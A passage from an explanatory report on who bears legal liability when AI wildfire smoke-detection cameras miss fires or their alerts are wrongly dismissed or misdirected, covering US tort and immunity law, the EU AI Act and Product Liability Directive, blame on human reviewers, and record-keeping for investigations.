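Courts have enforced such limits on monitoring companies' liability. In *Better Food Markets v. American District Telegraph* (1953), the California Supreme Court upheld a $50 limit in a burglar alarm contract after the alarm company failed to pass on signals of a break-in. California courts generally don't let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud, deliberate harm or gross negligence, but missing a single plume is none of these.

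The homeowners never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't bind them. But they would have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care. In *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), New York's highest court rejected a similar claim. A water company had contracted with a city to supply its hydrants, and a warehouse burned when the pressure was too low. The court held that the company's duty was to the city, not to the warehouse's owner.

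The homeowners' best argument is probably section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that California courts follow on this point. It applies to someone who undertakes a service that they should recognize as necessary to protect other people or their property. If they perform it carelessly, they can be liable for physical harm in any of three situations:

- their carelessness increased the risk
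- they took over a duty that their customer owed to the people harmed
- someone relied on them, and the harm followed from that reliance

If the software missed a fire, homeowners would usually be no worse off than if the camera had never existed. The homeowners' legal case would be much stronger if the fire agency had stopped staffing a lookout tower because the cameras were supposed to cover the same forest.

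The command center received no alert to act on. The utility generally has no duty to homeowners to find fires that it didn't start, but it may have one to its regulator. California's electric utilities must file wildfire mitigation plans, and the regulator can penalize them for failing to follow those plans. A utility that promised working cameras in its plan but left them switched off could therefore be penalized even if it owed the homeowners nothing.

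The University of California, which runs ALERTCalifornia, is a public body, so it can use the same statutory defenses as other public entities in the state, including one for the condition of fire protection equipment. That defense might cover a broken camera.

### If a vendor analyst dismisses the flag

An analyst's decision gives the homeowners something more specific to criticize, because the vendor's reviewer looked at an image of the smoke and rejected it. That rejection can close the alert before any fire agency sees the image.

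The homeowners would still have to prove carelessness, since reasonable reviewers sometimes make mistakes. In the test by Dewangan and colleagues, experienced readers missed about a quarter of the frames with smoke. A jury might forgive an analyst for rejecting a pale smudge in haze. It would probably be less forgiving if the analyst had skipped the next frame despite company instructions to check it, or if the company had left one person to review forty flags.

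Reliance would also be easier to show here, because agencies count on the vendor's check. Pano AI's chief executive told KBIA that a person reviews every alert, but that assurance covers only false alarms, so a company could keep it and still reject real fires.

An analyst at a private company also lacks the legal protection that a public dispatcher has, and so would have fewer defenses after wrongly rejecting the same image. California's statutory immunities cover public entities and their employees, and the definition of an employee excludes independent contractors.

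The command center again had nothing to act on, and the university's network is relevant only if its camera also showed the smoke. The utility is in a weaker position if its own staff review the detections, as at Pacific Gas and Electric's center in San Ramon, because it would then face the same questions about instructions and staffing as a vendor.

### If a dispatcher dismisses the alert

On June 17, 2024, Pano AI's system detected smoke in Mason County, Washington, and sent state dispatchers what Washington State (2025) calls the "first and only" alert. The dispatchers checked that the smoke wasn't from a residential burn and alerted local crews, who contained the Warden Fire at 15.6 acres. If the dispatchers had wrongly dismissed the smoke as burning yard waste, they would have had no other report to help them catch the mistake.

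In the hypothetical fire, the vendor has done its main job once it passes on a clear alert. The utility may have received the same alert, and it decides separately whether to turn off a power line. The homeowners' complaint is mainly against the command center, and California law gives the center several defenses.

| California Government Code | Who is not liable, and for what | Where it might apply |
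|---|---|---|
| Section 820.2 | A public employee, for using discretion that the job gives them, even badly | A considered choice to keep the last engine in reserve |
| Section 850 | A public entity or employee, for not providing fire protection | A canyon with no camera |
| Section 850.2 | A fire agency or its employee, for insufficient staff, equipment or facilities | One reviewer on a very busy afternoon |
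| Section 850.4 | A public entity or employee, for the condition of firefighting equipment or, apart from some vehicle accidents, for injuries caused in fighting fires | A broken camera, or a poor decision after crews set out |

None of these sections clearly covers a dispatcher who looks at smoke, takes it for dust and clicks "no". In *Johnson v. State of California* (1968), the state's supreme court limited the immunity for "discretion" in section 820.2 to basic policy decisions. Courts have since required evidence that the employee actually weighed the risks and benefits. The immunity might cover a recorded decision to hold back an engine because another fire was closer to houses, but it wouldn't cover a dismissal based on a two-second glance at a frame.

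Dispatchers have another possible defense. In *Eastburn v. Regional Fire Protection Authority* (2003), the same court applied a health and safety law that makes emergency personnel liable only for bad faith or gross negligence. That case began with a 911 call about an injured child, and courts might not extend the law's protection to a camera flag when nobody has yet identified a person in danger.

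The homeowners would face an even more basic obstacle. Under the *public duty doctrine*, which many states apply in some form, a duty to protect the public in general isn't a duty to any particular person. California courts often get to the same result by asking whether the agency had a special relationship with the person harmed. In *Cuffy v. City of New York* (1987), New York's highest court set out four requirements for such a relationship:

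- the city promised to act for the person, or began to
- its staff knew that doing nothing could lead to harm
- the person had direct contact with them
- the person justifiably relied on the promise

A camera flag meets almost none of these requirements, because there is no caller. A homeowner who phoned about smoke and was told engines were coming might have stayed home because of that, but a homeowner who never knew about the flag can't have relied on anyone's response to it.

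If the dispatcher works for the Forest Service, federal law applies. People can sue the US government for its employees' negligence, with an exception for "discretionary functions". Courts ask whether the employee had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. In *Miller v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court applied the exception to the Forest Service's decisions about dividing crews among several fires in Oregon. Deciding whether a gray patch is smoke or cloud looks much less like a policy choice, so the exception may not cover it.

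Under the first part of the federal test, the government loses the exception if a mandatory rule specifies exactly what a dispatcher must do, because the dispatcher then has no choice to make. An agency's lawyers might therefore prefer vague guidance to a clear rule such as "send an engine if in doubt". Vague guidance would be worse for the public, since a clear rule could have prevented the error at Truckee.

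### If crews go to the wrong place

In June 2012, firefighters took 16 hours to find the Waldo Canyon Fire in Colorado after the first report of smoke. According to Wildfire Today, a runner who had apparently been close to the fire called 911 four hours before they found it, but the dispatcher told him that the Forest Service was responding. The fire later burned 347 homes in Colorado Springs. No AI was involved here either, but the case shows that an agency can accept a report of smoke and still take most of a day to find the fire.

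Several parties can cause an error in the location of a fire detected by camera. The network may have recorded the wrong direction for its camera. The vendor may have sent precise coordinates when it had only a single view to base them on. The dispatcher may have typed the coordinates incorrectly or ignored a caller with better information. If the vendor had marked the location as uncertain and the dispatcher still sent the crew straight there, most of the responsibility would shift to the dispatcher's agency.

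California's section 850.4 seems more likely to protect the agency in this case, because crews had already set out to fight the fire. A court would still have to decide whether an injury from a fire the crews hadn't reached was "caused in fighting fires".

In Washington State, the legal duty to people who need help can differ between agencies. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), a woman had called 911 about her husband's heart attack, and crews went to the wrong building although she had given the right address. The state's supreme court held that the city owed the couple reasonable care in responding. But under a state statute, the forest fire agency owes its duty to the public in general, rather than to individuals, when it acts in good faith. A homeowner whose house burned because that agency sent crews to the wrong valley would probably have a weaker case than the Norgs did.

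In all four versions, the homeowners must also prove that a correct response would probably have saved their homes. They might be able to prove this if the response was delayed several hours in calm weather, but might not if it was delayed seven minutes in a 40 mph wind.

### European rules

Under Article 6 and Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, high-risk AI systems include those intended to classify emergency calls from people, dispatch emergency services, or set priorities for dispatching them. Smoke detection software classifies camera images rather than calls, so whether this entry covers it depends on whether the provider intends it to dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities.

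The entry would cover software that ranks fires for a dispatch center or sends engines by itself. It probably doesn't cover software that only draws a box around possible smoke for an analyst, because people then decide whether there is a fire and whether to send anyone. Many systems fall between the two, such as those that attach a certainty score that dispatchers use to decide which alerts to open first.

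Providers can also avoid the high-risk classification if their listed system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. A vendor could argue that flagging smoke is preparation for a human decision. One reply is that no human decides anything about smoke the software didn't flag, so the software greatly influences the outcome. That reply seems stronger where an agency has stopped using lookouts.

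Utilities might also come under a different entry, which covers safety components in the supply of electricity. A system that helps decide when to cut power to a line could qualify.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to design for human oversight, so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness is a weak remedy, since warnings barely helped the participants in Skitka's experiments. Article 26 is more practical because it requires organizations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that gave the job to a dispatcher with no time to open the images would have trouble meeting that standard.

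These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The new Product Liability Directive starts sooner and may matter more to homeowners. It covers products, including software, put on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim for injury and for damage to private property without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

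The directive also covers products meant to prevent damage. A court deciding whether such a product is defective must consider its failure to prevent the damage, and the directive's introduction gives smoke alarms as an example. Wildfire detection software seems close to that example. But one missed fire wouldn't automatically prove a defect, because no buyer could reasonably expect the software to detect smoke hidden behind a ridge.

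The directive fits an analyst's mistaken dismissal of a fire less well, because human review is a service. The homeowner might have to rely on national negligence law for that part of the claim. A company that sells software and review together would then face different rules depending on which failed, and it would have an incentive to blame the analyst.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts emphasized the operators'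 errors, although the design of the controls and automation had shaped what the operators could understand.

Smoke review fits her description well. A reviewer may see nineteen false flags for every fire, have 90 seconds for each, and never learn about past mistakes. After a disaster, the log shows that reviewer's name next to the word "dismissed". It doesn't show which manager scheduled only one person for the afternoon or which developer chose the alarm threshold. If the software missed the fire, the log has no entry at all. Keeping better records of dismissals could therefore shift even more of the blame onto reviewers, unless someone also records the staffing and the settings.

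The Angora fire partly supports her argument. The highway patrol removed two dispatchers, with 27 and 17 years of experience, from their posts for 60 days, while the commission found serious problems with the whole dispatch system. But the dispatchers had broken a clear rule meant to prevent exactly this mistake, so it wasn't unfair to ask them why.

Others think accountability needs a person who can answer for the decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose that a system's actions should always be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system's capabilities and their own responsibility for it. Without a named reviewer, a vendor could blame its software and an agency could blame the vendor, leaving no one to answer to homeowners.

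The two positions can be reconciled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's person could be the manager who designed the review rather than the reviewer at the screen. A reviewer should answer for ignoring an instruction or not looking at the image, but ordinary errors are something an organization can predict. If reviewers reject one in ten real fires, whoever decided that one review was enough has accepted that rate in advance, so it makes little sense to discipline the reviewer who happened to be on duty when a real fire was rejected.

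The Mono County jurors who examined the Pack Fire found that the county's dispatchers also worked as jailers, had limited training and lacked written procedures for particular emergencies. They concluded that the underlying problems were systemic and didn't come from any one person.

### Records that would settle the question

An investigator who wants to know which of the four versions happened needs more than a list of confirmed alerts.

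| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Images from nearby cameras, including unflagged ones | Was smoke visible, and did the software miss it? |
| Time, position and score of each flag, with the software version and alarm threshold | When did the software flag the smoke, and at what setting? |
| Time the reviewer opened and closed the flag, and how many others were waiting | Did the flag wait too long, or did the reviewer rush? |
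| Decision, reviewer and reason, such as "dust" or "permitted burn" | Did the reviewer misread the image or misjudge the need for a response? |
| The burn list and weather shown on the screen at that moment | Did the reviewer have correct information? |
| Bearings, coordinates and margin of error in the alert | Did the wrong location come from the camera, the software or a person? |
| Time each recipient opened the alert, and when and where crews went | Did the delay happen before or after the alert reached the agency? |

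The reason for a dismissal is probably the easiest thing to leave out. If an entry reads only "rejected", investigators can't tell whether the reviewer thought the smoke was dust or recognized it as smoke but trusted an old burn notice. The first reviewer may need better images, while the second needed a current list of burns. Reviewers could pick from a menu of half a dozen reasons in a second or two. They should do this when they dismiss the detection, because anyone who explains a dismissal after houses have burned has a strong motive to remember it favorably.

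All the clocks must also agree. The Angora dispute was over seven to nine minutes, so a clock three minutes off in one center would have changed the answer considerably.

Keeping the rejected flags takes little storage. At 100 flags a day, with ten one-megabyte images each, a year's worth would take about 365 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping every image is much harder, since 8 million images of the same size would add 8 terabytes every day. A network could delete most of them after a few weeks if it first saved the footage from around the start of every reported fire.

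Review records should be kept for as long as people can sue over a fire. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and both providers and users must generally keep them for at least six months. In California, property owners usually have three years to sue a private company for damage, so a vendor that deleted its logs after six months could destroy evidence before anyone asked for it. The contract should set a longer period and give the fire agency its own copy, so that a vendor that dismissed a real fire doesn't hold the only record of that decision.
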